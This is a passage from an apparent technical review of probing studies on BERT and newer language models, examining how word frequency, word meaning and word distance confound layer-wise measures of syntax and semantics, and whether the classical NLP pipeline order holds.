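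Adding unusual tags makes tagging appear two layers later by one measure and one layer earlier by the other, though the model is unchanged. The expected layer also depends on the mix of usual and unusual tags, and it gives unusual tags extra weight because they gain more from context. With a gain of 26 points on unusual tags and 3 on usual ones, unusual tags would have about half the weight even if they made up only a tenth of the data.

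The proportions vary with the type of text, so a word's usual tag can vary too. *Tagging French Without Lexical Probabilities* repeats an example from the linguist Atro Voutilainen. In two large general collections of English, "cover" is a noun in 40% of cases and a verb in the rest, but in a car maintenance manual it is always a noun. Noun is therefore an unusual tag for "cover" if a probe is trained on general text, but the usual one if it is trained on the manual.

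Word frequency can shift the best layer in a similar way in experiments other than probing. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) used the layers of a language model as targets for decoding words from readers' brain activity. For frequent words, the gain was largest at layers 1 and 2. For rare words, it was largest at layer 8 with one decoder and layer 15 with another.

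One remedy is to test ambiguous and unambiguous words separately. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) takes its main tagging examples only from words that occur at least ten times and have the same tag in at least 98% of cases. It tests ambiguous words in a separate set of short phrases that include the nearest content words on either side, with up to 500 examples each of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. An uncontrolled mix of ambiguous and unambiguous words within one score therefore can't explain a difference between the two sets.

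## Word meaning and word distance as shortcuts in tests of syntax

Subjects and objects, like usual part-of-speech tags, are often easy to guess from the words alone. Given only "chopped", "chef" and "onion", most people would guess that the chef did the chopping. In *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022), people guessing this way picked the subject correctly about 89% of the time in English and 87% in Russian, and a trained classifier reached a median of 87% across 30 languages. The study concludes that cues such as word order are necessary in at most 10–15% of natural sentences. A probe tested on ordinary text can therefore seem to find grammatical roles in layers that contain little more than the words themselves.

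### Typical and swapped sentences

In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained a probe, a small two-layer network, for each layer of BERT-base and GPT-2, using the vectors of 864 subjects and 864 objects. Each probe receives one noun's vector and outputs the probability that the noun is a subject. They also trained a probe on the plain word vectors, before the model adds position information, and used it to separate the easy test examples from the rest. A noun is typical if this probe predicts its role correctly, and atypical if it doesn't. "Chef" would probably be typical as a subject and atypical as an object.

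Probe accuracy for typical nouns was high from layer 0 onward. For atypical nouns, probes on the early layers mostly predicted the word's usual role. Accuracy on these nouns improved gradually over the first half of the network, and probes could reliably identify the correct role only after the middle layers. The results for GPT-2 were similar.

Part of this contrast comes from how the two groups are defined. Nouns count as typical if the word-vector probe classifies them correctly and atypical if it doesn't, so accuracy on the atypical group starts at zero whatever BERT does. A probe trained separately on the next layer will also make somewhat different mistakes, so it will get some atypical nouns right by chance. Neither effect explains why accuracy keeps rising up to the middle layers.

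Averaging over both groups hides this rise. Suppose typical nouns score 95% at every layer, while atypical ones go from 10% at layer 1 to 80% at layer 7. If 85% of the examples are typical, the overall score goes from about 82% to 93%, and grammatical role seems to be available almost from the first layer. With equal numbers of each, the overall score goes from 52.5% to 87.5%.

The expected layer avoids this mistake because it excludes layer 0, but shortcuts that use only a neighbouring word can still lower it.

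Even when a natural sentence has an atypical subject, a probe can use the other words as a shortcut. In "The onion made the chef cry", an example from Papadimitriou and colleagues, the onion is an unusual subject, but the other words make the right reading likely. They therefore searched treebanks (collections of sentences with annotated syntax) for clauses whose subject and object they could swap, turning "The chef chopped the onion" into "The onion chopped the chef". The two nouns had to match in number, and neither could be a pronoun or part of a compound. One of the automatically generated sentences is "A hand raises her girl."

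The original and swapped sentences contain the same words, so a probe that used only the words would give "onion" the same role in both. The probes' predictions instead changed with the noun's position, and in the higher layers the probes classified both versions accurately. This is much better evidence that BERT's vectors reflect word order than a high score on ordinary sentences would be.

The probe could still have used a crude rule, such as that subjects come early in the sentence. To check this, the team trained and tested probes on sentences whose words they had shuffled, moving none more than two places. Accuracy held steady on typical nouns but was close to chance on atypical ones, so rough position was not enough to classify the atypical nouns. The check is less reliable for short clauses, because moving each noun two places can reverse their order. In "the chef chopped the onion",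 "chef" can move from second to fourth place and "onion" from fifth to third.

Comparisons of whole-sentence vectors give less favourable results. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, started from 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author", where either person could plausibly do the saving. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the similarity of two sentence vectors reflected their grammatical structure but not whether the roles were the same or reversed. Human similarity ratings did reflect the roles. So did some attention heads, which pass information between tokens, regardless of the sentences' structure.

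These results are compatible with those for swapped sentences, because a noun's vector can contain its grammatical role even if the role has little effect on the sentence's vector. Shared words may also explain some of the similarity. "The author saved the lawyer" has the same words as the original, while the passive version, "the author was saved by the lawyer", adds "was" and "by".

### Syntax trees as distances between vectors

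Structural probes test for a whole syntax tree instead of a single role. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, proposed that the distance between two words' vectors might correspond to their distance in the tree, which is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link away.

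The raw vectors also contain a lot of information unrelated to syntax, so the probe first transforms them with a matrix B. Training adjusts B so that, for the vectors h_i and h_j of any two words,

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

Squared distance suits trees because, if every link is a step of length 1 in its own perpendicular direction, two words n links apart have a squared distance of n by Pythagoras' theorem. To recover a tree, an algorithm connects all the words using the smallest possible total distance. The usual score is the share of correct links it recovers, ignoring their direction and type. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines.

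Word meaning can also help a probe score well on tests of syntax. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on normal sentences and tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the real ones but the syntax trees stayed the same. The share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa for a variant of the structural probe trained to predict the tree itself. BERT still beat a baseline of word vectors and positions by 20.4 points.

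The original structural probe was scored by the correlation between predicted and true tree distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignored the words shrank from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 achieved by linking each word to the next.

The probes evidently relied on some cues that invented words don't provide. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes were trained only on normal sentences and might have done better if they had also been trained on nonsense. Invented words may also disrupt the model's own processing. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) extends this kind of test to grammatical nonsense in five languages, and reports larger drops for models that predict text from left to right than for masked models like BERT.

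Knowing which words tend to occur together is not enough to recover a syntax tree. Vigneaux and colleagues probed a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words in random order. The probe recovered at most 9.3% of the links between words, compared with 81.5% for BERT-base. Random guessing would do about as well as the probe did on this RoBERTa. In a 20-word sentence, for example, a tree uses 19 of the 190 possible links, so a random tree gets 10% of them right on average.

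### Distance and nesting in controlled sentences

Structural probes also tend to link words that are close together. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* measured this bias in probes trained on about 11,800 ordinary sentences, using layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. It tested the probes on 80,000 generated sentences that varied in word distance and nesting.

| Construction | Example | What varies |
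|---|---|---|
| Added adverbs | The mouse quickly and silently moves | Distance from subject to verb |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Distance and number of intervening nouns |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Depth, with inner pairs closer together |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Depth, at a constant distance |

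Adverbs alone made the subject-verb link much harder to recover, even though they introduce no other noun that could be the subject. A distance of three words reduced accuracy by 40 percentage points.

To test depth, the study used the innermost pair in centre-embedded sentences, such as "fox" and "protects", which are always adjacent. Accuracy fell by a similar amount as the nesting got deeper. But the raw vectors did as well as the trained probes in this test, probably because neighbouring words have similar vectors. Within a single sentence, however, inner pairs scored higher than outer ones despite being deeper, apparently because their shorter distance mattered more. In right-branching sentences, where distance stays constant, accuracy generally fell with depth but partly recovered for the last pair.

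Even when only one prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, the probe produced more wrong trees than correct ones. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", for example, it tended to link the verb to both nouns. Errors were more common when both nouns were singular or both plural, so that either could agree with the verb. BERT-large had less difficulty with these sentences.

The study suggests several possible causes. Most links in the training text connect adjacent words, so the probe may learn to prefer neighbours. The models may also encode syntax in a form that a linear transformation can't extract, or they may not encode some of it. The controlled sentences can't distinguish between these explanations.

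The experiment tested only one layer per model, but a probe's tendency to connect adjacent words could easily distort a comparison between layers. A probe can recover many syntactic links in ordinary text this way, even if a low layer contains little more than words and their positions.

### Small and large units in BERT

*Derivational Probing* uses structural probes to make this kind of comparison. It trains them cumulatively, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick did, and builds a complete tree for every test sentence at each step. It scores two sets of links separately. The small units are the links inside a phrase, such as those from "a" and "major" to "stir" in "The concert caused a major stir". The large unit is the set of links from the main verb to its direct dependents, here "concert" and "stir". The paper then calculates an expected layer for each unit from the gains in correct links.

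The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, 5,000 of them for testing, and repeated the training with five random seeds. In all four sentence types, BERT's expected layers were higher for the main verb's links. The authors interpret this as evidence that BERT builds small phrases first.

Word distance could produce the same order, since links inside phrases are usually shorter. In the newspaper text that Vigneaux and colleagues analysed, 90% of adjectives are within two words of their noun, and 90% of articles and similar words are within three. For distance from the verb, 90% of objects are within four words and 90% of subjects are within seven. The published examples of the four sentence types show a smaller and less regular difference. In the table, adjacent words have a distance of 1.

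| Sentence | Main verb's links | Average | Links inside phrases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concert caused a major stir | 1, 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 1.33 |
| The match ended in a goalless draw | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 3, 2, 1 | 1.75 |
| Her parents were music professors | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| The film received positive reviews from critics | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

*Derivational Probing* doesn't compare links of equal length. It uses only single clauses, which removes many of the longest links, but in three of the four examples the links to the main verb are still longer than those inside phrases. In the second example, the links inside phrases are longer on average, mainly because "in" is three words from "draw", yet the main verb's links had the higher expected layer in this sentence type too. If that example is typical, distance alone can't explain the result. A proper test would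 compare links of the same length across the two units, such as "caused" to "stir" and "in" to "draw", which are both three words apart.

Links matched by distance would still differ in how predictable they are. "The" nearly always belongs to a noun just after it, so a probe can learn that link without much information about the sentence. The link between a verb and its object is less predictable. The authors acknowledge that they did not fully control for cues from word meaning, and suggest repeating the experiment with invented words.

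The paper also tested whether the layer at which these links appear matters for the model's predictions. BERT was given pairs such as the sentence about senators who "avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base preferred the correct verb in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. When BERT-base failed, the main verb's links tended to appear in earlier layers than in successful cases, whereas in BERT-large they appeared in later ones. The paper infers that there is an ideal range of layers for combining phrases. Distance is unlikely to explain these differences, because the sentences follow one template. However, the comparison rests on only 16 failures in BERT-base and 17 in BERT-large, and the two models show opposite patterns.

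### Predicting the vectors from labelled features

In all these experiments, the probe predicts a property from the model's vectors, and word identity can help it do so. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, instead use an encoding probe, which predicts the vectors from labelled features and measures how much worse the prediction gets without some of them. Conditional probing also controls for information already available from the word, but the encoding probe lets researchers compare several kinds of feature on the same scale.

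The probe is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Its error is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the features fail to predict:

UV = squared prediction error / total variation = 1 − R²

The contribution of the syntactic features is then

UV(without syntactic features) − UV(with all features)

Suppose the error is 0.40 with all features, 0.45 without syntactic features, 0.60 without word features, and 0.75 without either. Syntactic features contribute 0.05 and word features contribute 0.20, but removing both raises the error by 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is variation that either set can predict when the other is missing. An ordinary probe for grammatical category could get a high score by using this overlap, whereas the encoding probe counts it toward neither set.

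For BERT, Shen and colleagues used about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. They represented each word by a fastText vector, which is the same in every sentence. At every layer, removing these word features increased the error more than removing the syntactic features. Removing the syntactic features also increased the error, so those features predicted something about BERT's vectors that the word features did not. The team found similar patterns in RoBERTa and ModernBERT.

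The syntactic contribution may come from features other than grammatical category. The syntactic set also includes the word's grammatical relation, its depth in the tree, the depth of the whole tree, the word's position and the length of the sentence. The experiment removed all of these features together. BERT's input includes each word's position, so position alone could account for part of the syntactic contribution, even in low layers.

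The word features are also an imperfect substitute for word identity. A linear classifier predicted part of speech correctly from the fastText vectors only 62.8% of the time. Even for a word that is always a noun, the part-of-speech label can therefore improve the regression by adding information that could have been inferred from the exact word. Some of the apparent contribution of syntax may be information about words.

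The larger contribution of the word features is also uncertain because they had 100 dimensions. In a test on a speech model, reducing them to 25 dimensions left about 57% of their contribution, and reducing them to 10 left 29%. Shen and colleagues therefore advise caution in ranking different kinds of feature and consider it more reliable to compare the same feature across models.

Removing only part of speech from a regression that also included each word's identity would come closer to isolating grammatical category. But if a word always has the same category, its identity determines the category, and no choice of features can separate the two. The evidence would have to come from words with more than one category, like "run", and the result would again depend on how many of them the dataset contains.

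## Re-analysis of the BERT results with statistical tests, random seeds and token positions

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) used statistical tests to check how well published results fit the pipeline order. They tested the findings of Tenney, Das and Pavlick and of a second 2019 study with a similar conclusion. They then built a new probe to measure how much such results vary between sentences and between training runs.

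### Ten sentence-level tasks

The second study, *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019), probed each layer of BERT-base separately. Each label describes a whole sentence, and the probe's only input is the vector of a marker that BERT adds before the first word. The ten tasks come from *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018), which sorts them into three levels. The last column of the table lists the layers that score within one percentage point of the best layer.

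| Task | Level | What the probe must predict | Best layer | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | Number of words, in ranges | 3 | 2–3 |
| Word content | Surface | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 4 | 4–5 |
| Tree depth | Syntactic | Levels in the parse tree | 6 | 2, 5–6 |
| Top constituents | Syntactic | Sequence of the largest phrases | 7 | 6–9 |
| Word swap | Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 9 | 9–12 |
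| Tense | Semantic | Whether the main verb is past or present | 9 | 5–12 |
| Subject number | Semantic | Singular or plural | 6 | 6–10 |
| Object number | Semantic | Singular or plural | 7 | 4–9 |
| Odd word | Semantic | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 12 | 11–12 |
| Clause swap | Semantic | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | 9 | 9–10 |

Conneau and colleagues had already dealt with some confounders. For example, longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so they sampled sentences in which length and depth were not correlated.

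All three syntactic tasks peak between layers 6 and 9, and so do four of the five semantic ones, although Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT has surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Accuracy also barely changes around many of the peaks. On tense, for example, it stays between 89.7% and 90.0% from layer 6 to layer 11. With 10,000 test sentences, the standard error of a score near 90% is 0.3 points, so choosing layer 9 as the best layer for tense is close to arbitrary.

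The surface tasks do differ from the others. BERT's input already includes each word's position, and this information decreases in higher layers, so the difference does not come from BERT performing a surface step first. At layer 12, the probe predicts sentence length correctly 69.5% of the time, compared with 90.9% for a copy of BERT with random weights. Training apparently causes the upper layers to replace this information with something else.

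In the same study, Jawahar and colleagues masked a verb and had the probe predict from its vector whether the verb should be singular or plural. They grouped the sentences by how many nouns of the wrong number stood between subject and verb. With no such nouns, the subject and verb were 1.5 words apart on average, and 85% of the rise in accuracy between layer 1 and the best layer had occurred by layer 5. With four, they were 13.3 words apart on average, and only 56% of the rise had occurred by layer 5. This fits the argument of Slobodkin and colleagues that long examples need more layers, although the number of misleading nouns rises along with the distance.

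### Testing the order of the three levels

Kendall's rank correlation compares two rankings by counting the pairs of items that are in the same order in both and the pairs that are in opposite orders. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when the two counts are about equal.

Niu and colleagues numbered the levels 1 to 3 and found that their correlation with each task's best layer was 0.596 over all ten tasks, but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. Of the 15 pairs of a syntactic and a semantic task, the semantic task peaks at a higher layer in eight, a lower layer in three and the same layer in four. Dropping the surface tasks after seeing the result is questionable, but reasonable here because the old software had no stage for counting words.

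They also tried assigning each task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the highest product of accuracies. The correlation without surface tasks then fell to 0.049, with eight pairs in the expected order and seven reversed. Tense moved from layer 9 to layer 5 and lost only half a point of accuracy, which shows that small differences in accuracy determine the layer assigned to some of these tasks.

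The result depends heavily on which tasks count as semantic. Conneau and colleagues call the boundary "somewhat arbitrary", and Niu and colleagues agree that tense and number are arguably syntactic. If the three tense and number tasks move to the syntactic group, the semantic task peaks at a higher layer in ten of the 12 remaining pairs and ties in the other two, and the correlation rises from 0.269 to 0.60. The two semantic tasks left are too few to give a pipeline much support, but the original correlation is not strong evidence against one either, because it more than doubles when three debatable labels change.

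Tense and number also have a shortcut that the other two semantic tasks lack. In 95.2% of the tense test sentences, the main verb's tense is the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can do well without finding the main verb. Conneau and colleagues found that an average of plain word vectors did well on tense and number but no better than chance on odd words and clause swaps. The early, flat curves for tense and number may therefore reflect this shortcut more than the level of language the tasks test.

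### Testing the 2019 pipeline study

Niu and colleagues numbered the eight tasks in the study by Tenney, Das and Pavlick from 1 (part of speech) to 8 (relation classification). They then calculated Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

| Measure in BERT-large | Correlation with pipeline order | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
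| Centre of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Unevenness of the gains over layers | −0.869 | 0.005 |

The expected layer, which is based on gains in score, follows the pipeline order closely, but the centre of gravity, which is based on the mixing weights, has no significant correlation with that order. With only eight tasks, the usual 95% interval around the correlation of 0.319 runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the test can't rule out a strong relationship. The numbering of the tasks also lowers the correlation. Proto-roles and relation classification had no fixed place in the traditional pipeline and are numbered seventh and eighth here, but their near-equal mixing weights keep their centres of gravity near the middle of the model.

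The third row is the more serious problem for the pipeline reading. Unevenness here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the gains from an equal spread across layers. Tasks early in the pipeline get their gains from a few layers, while later tasks get theirs from many. Every task's gains peak within the first four layers, and six of the eight peak at the first, so later tasks differ from earlier ones mainly in that their gains continue further into the higher layers.

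A long tail is enough to raise the expected layer. Suppose one task gets all its gain equally from layers 1 to 4 of a 24-layer model. Its expected layer is 2.5. A second task gets half its gain equally from layers 1 to 4 and the other half equally from all 24 layers, which average 12.5. Its expected layer is (2.5 + 12.5)/2 = 7.5, yet layers 7 and 8 each supply only about 2% of its gain, the same as every other layer after the fourth.

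The second task still needs the upper layers more than the first does, so the order of the two is real. But the number is not evidence that one stage begins only once an earlier one has finished. Niu and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a pipeline is at best inconclusive. This seems right for a pipeline of separate stages, but it is too harsh for the milder claim that some tasks get more of their gains from higher layers.

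### Can layer numbers be averaged?

Niu and colleagues also call the expected layer a statistical fallacy, because it averages layer numbers, which are ordinal data. Ordinal data give the order of items but not the distance between them, like finishing places in a race. An average treats all steps as equal, so it may distort the comparison if the step from layer 1 to layer 2 changes the vectors far more than the step from layer 20 to layer 21.

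However, layer numbers give a count as well as an order. Each layer of BERT performs one round of the same kind of computation, so it is meaningful to say that a task's gains arrive after 2.5 layers on average. The claim becomes doubtful only when a reader takes the number as an amount of linguistic processing or as the place where that processing happens.

A simple test can also show whether the order of two tasks depends on the spacing of the layers. For each task, add up the share of the total gain reached by each layer. If no gains are negative and one task is ahead at every layer before the last, its average layer is lower under any increasing numbering of the layers. The two tasks used earlier to illustrate the expected layer pass this test. Task A has 50%, 80%, 95% and 100% of its total gain by layers 1 to 4, while task B has 10%, 40%, 80% and 100%.

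When the shares cross, the order of the tasks' average layers can depend on how the layers are numbered. Suppose task C gets all its gain at layer 2, and task D gets half at layer 1 and half at layer 4. C's average is 2 and D's is 2.5. If a better scale of processing placed the four layers at 1, 3, 3.5 and 4, C's average would be 3 and D's would still be 2.5, so the order would reverse.

An average layer is therefore a useful summary when the gains cluster around one point, or when the cumulative shares of two tasks do not cross. It is a poor summary when a task's gains occur in two separate groups of layers or spread over the whole model. Fayyaz and colleagues rejected the mixing weights as unreliable but still summarised their own scores with a weighted average of layer numbers, which they printed beside the full curves.

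As an alternative to averaging layer numbers, Niu and colleagues ranked the 24 layers by their gain on each task and used Kendall's correlation to compare that ranking with the order of the layers. A task whose gains shrink steadily from the bottom layer to the top gets a coefficient of 1, and a task with later gains gets a lower one. The coefficient was 0.659 for part of speech and 0.261 for relation classification. The pipeline order of the tasks largely holds under this measure. The coefficients correlate with it at −0.793 (p = 0.02) and put 23 of the 28 pairs of tasks in that order.

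This measure has its own weakness, because a gain of ten points and a gain of a tenth of a point can be adjacent in the ranking. Random changes in the order of many tiny gains therefore count as much as a difference between large ones. Niu and colleagues themselves assume equal steps, since Pearson's correlation treats the eight pipeline positions as evenly spaced.

### A probe for tokens and layers

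Tenney, Das and Pavlick used the same mixing weights for every sentence. Niu and colleagues wanted weights that could differ between sentences and also show which words mattered. Their probe, GridLoc, treats BERT's output for a sentence as a grid with one row per layer and one column per token, then condenses the grid in two steps.

In the first step, a small recurrent network reads the vectors of one layer and gives every token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weighted sum of the token vectors is then a single vector for that layer:

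v(l) = Σ a(t, l) · h(t, l)

Here h(t, l) is BERT's vector for token t at layer l, a(t, l) is its weight, and the sum runs over the tokens. In the second step, the probe scores the layer vectors in the same way, obtains a weight b(l) for each layer, and adds them up:

v = Σ b(l) · v(l)

A small network then predicts the label from v. Each grid cell has a weight of b(l) · a(t, l) in v. For example, if layer 6 has a weight of 0.5 and a verb has a weight of 0.8 within that layer, the verb's vector at layer 6 has a weight of 0.4 in v.

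Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the ten sentence-level tasks with BERT-base. They used 20 random seeds, which set the probe's starting values, and recorded the weights after each of 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, for a total of 600 results per task. The correlation between a task's level and its highest-weighted layer was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them.

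These figures agree with the re-test of Jawahar and colleagues, but the 600 results add less certainty than 600 independent results would. They all come from one copy of BERT and the same ten tasks, with the same debatable labels. The 30 epochs of one run are not independent either, and the early ones may be mostly noise. In one run on the odd-word task, the layer weights did not settle until about epoch 15. Repeating the training shows how stable the probe is, but not whether another set of syntactic and semantic tasks would separate more clearly.

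The layer weights varied a lot. On word swaps, the highest-weighted layer had a standard deviation of 2.16 layers across sentences with one seed and 0.78 with another. The first seed also produced a cluster of sentences at layer 12, which the second did not. Across tasks, the standard deviation ranged from 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 for tense, and it was above 1 for six of the ten tasks.

Niu and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust explanations based on layers. But the seed changes only the probe, while BERT stays frozen, so differences between seeds come from the probe. Tense, the task with the most variation, is also the one where eight layers score within a point of each other. When several layers work equally well, training may put the weight on any of them. Variation between sentences within a single run could reflect something in BERT, but these near-ties could also produce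 it.

Rankings from a single seed are risky. Some pairs of tasks differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 layers, far less than the spread GridLoc found across seeds, and that spread is not visible in one training run.

### Which words the probe uses

The weights over tokens were much steadier. For nine of the ten tasks, GridLoc gave most weight to the same token at nearly every layer, and that token usually had an obvious connection to the task. For tense, the token was the verb or its ending, such as "-ed". For subject and object number, it was the noun or its plural ending. In the tasks with altered sentences, the probe focused on the words that had been swapped, the word that had been replaced, or the conjunction when two clauses had changed places.

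Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) had found much the same positions by another method in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*. They gave the probe a plain average of the token vectors, without attention weights. To measure a token's contribution, they multiplied its vector by the gradient, which shows how the probability of the correct label responds to small changes in the average. Verb endings, swapped words and the conjunctions "and" and "but" again stood out.

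The two methods gave different results for sentence length. GridLoc attended to the marker at the start of the sentence, while Mohebbi and colleagues found the full stop and the closing marker most important. But they had left the starting marker out of the average, so it could not have ranked highest.

Some of their evidence needs no probe. They compared each token's vector in an original sentence with its vector after two clauses had swapped places. The conjunction's vector changed considerably, while the vectors of other words hardly changed. BERT therefore encodes the odd order at the conjunction.

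Not every stable position is informative about BERT, though. In the tense task, the verb's ending already marks the tense in the text, so a probe on plain word vectors would presumably rely on the verb too. The swapped words and the conjunctions are more informative, because the word "and" alone doesn't show that the clauses around it are in the wrong order.

Tree depth was the exception, because GridLoc attended to different words at different layers. Prepositions received their highest weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0, pronouns at 6.7, punctuation at 7.2 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues conclude that the probe must have found the parts of speech in BERT's vectors, since the training labels contained only depths. They also conclude that if words of different categories matter at different layers, information from a single level of the pipeline is spread over several layers.

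The first conclusion goes further than the evidence. English has few prepositions, so a probe can identify "of" or "at" as a word without using information about its category. Word identity is easiest to read in the lower layers, where the word-content task peaks, which might be why prepositions matter there. The second conclusion is better supported, but it concerns which positions this probe uses to predict depth. Niu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how the pattern relates to depth.

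### Attention weights as evidence

GridLoc's results matter only if a high weight means that a layer or token is important to the prediction. Niu and colleagues say that attention has generally proven a good indicator of importance, citing *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019). That paper is a poor source for the claim because it concludes that attention is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

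Serrano and Smith trained text classifiers and removed the inputs to the attention layer one at a time, starting with the highest weight, until the predicted class changed. If the weights measured importance well, a few removals should have been enough. Often they weren't, and removing only the highest-weighted input usually left the prediction unchanged. In ten of the 16 models that mixed context into the word vectors, ranking the inputs by gradient instead required fewer removals for more than half of the test texts. Attention did better in models without such mixing.

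These results apply quite directly to GridLoc. Some of the classifiers attended first to words and then to sentences, much as GridLoc attends to tokens and then layers. BERT's vector for each token also encodes context, so a weight on one token may reflect information from another.

*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reports that randomly rearranging the attention weights often hardly changed a model's output. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) showed that the weights can themselves carry information to the classifier. This could in principle happen in GridLoc, because the network that sets the token weights reads the whole layer. It might attend to a comma in one class of sentence and a full stop in another, and that choice would reveal the class whatever those tokens' vectors contained.

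*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) is more favourable, finding that attention weights match other measures of importance when the prediction depends on them. The gradient results provide that kind of support for GridLoc's token weights, but the layer weights, which are the ones that bear on the pipeline, have no such support. Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so a probe can move weight between them with little effect on its performance. A direct check would be to remove the highest-weighted layer from the sum and see whether the predictions change.

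### Syntax and semantics in parallel

Niu and colleagues suggest another reading of the 2019 results, in which all of BERT's layers carry surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel, and semantic information is spread more evenly across them. They add that the strict pipeline was only ever a convenient abstraction. Early machine translation researchers wanted each stage to pass on as much ambiguity as possible, and those who adopted separate stages around 1980 soon described them as flexible.

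The flat curves for tense and number fit the parallel interpretation. The tasks that words alone cannot solve fit it less well. Their scores at layer 1 are close to the 50% expected by chance, so the information they require is not yet readable there and cannot be processed in parallel with the rest. By layer 4, accuracy has made 66% of its eventual rise above chance on word swaps, 59% on odd words and 28% on clause swaps.

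The syntactic task and one of the semantic tasks rise almost together, and only clause swaps rise later, so this isn't a clean pipeline either. Clause swaps also require the probe to compare the longest stretches of text, whereas a word swap involves two neighbours. The late rise could therefore come from distance, meaning or both, and these ten tasks do not separate the two.

A recent experiment on a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3, supports parts of both readings. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* measured similarity between sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, and between paraphrases, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the closest neighbours match). Sentences with matching parts of speech scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and stayed high until the last layer.

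In that model, syntax is readable throughout, which fits the parallel reading, but shared meaning appears only after some processing, which fits the pipeline reading. The early syntactic similarity may come partly from the words themselves, since most words have a usual part of speech. The sentences were at most ten words long, which keeps differences in distance small but excludes the long examples that changed the order of tasks in BERT.

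## Newer models: where a property can be read and where it affects behaviour

Most language models since BERT read text from left to right, and many are far larger than BERT. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested whether the layers of newer models still follow a common pattern by probing 25 models, from BERT-base with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The abstract of another version of the paper reports a pipeline-like order for eight English tasks, but this alone doesn't show whether the tasks or the lengths of their examples produced the order. The detailed results concern two simpler properties of single words, for which length is not a problem.

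### Word identity and inflection

One property is the lexeme, or dictionary word, which "walk" and "walked" share. The other is inflection, the grammatical form that "walked" and "jumped" share. For each layer, Li and Subramani trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear one with 64 hidden units. They used the same words for both properties, so different examples can't explain a difference between the results for lexeme and inflection.

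In English, the linear probe identified the lexeme 80–100% of the time in the early layers, and its accuracy fell with depth in every family of models, most steeply in BERT and similar models. The probe's accuracy on inflection stayed at roughly 90–100% in every layer. The same contrast appeared in five other languages and was sharpest in Turkish, where lexeme accuracy fell from 95% to 25%.

These curves don't describe a sequence of processing steps. Word identity would come first in a ranking by peak accuracy, but the model receives the word as input and doesn't need to compute it. Inflection is available at every layer, so it has no particular place in an order.

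Part of the contrast may also come from the difficulty of the two tasks, as Li and Subramani acknowledge. The 54,816 words in the English data cover 7,848 lexemes but only eight inflection categories, an average of about seven examples per lexeme and nearly 7,000 per category. Rare lexemes account for most of the errors, so a dataset with more rare lexemes would give a lower curve. The Turkish dataset is the smallest of the six, and each of its word forms occurs only 1.8 times on average, compared with 4.7 in English. Its steep fall may therefore reflect the data as well as the language.

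The high overall accuracy on inflection obscures lower accuracy on some forms. Averaged over BERT-base's layers, the linear probe correctly classified 97% of singular nouns but only 76% of superlatives such as "tallest". Superlatives make up 0.5% of the English words, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

### Control tasks and selectivity

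A probe can also score well by memorising which label goes with which word. To measure this, Li and Subramani used control tasks, a method that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They gave every word form a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Walked" might always have label 3 and "jumped" label 7. These labels follow no pattern, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

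selectivity at layer l = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

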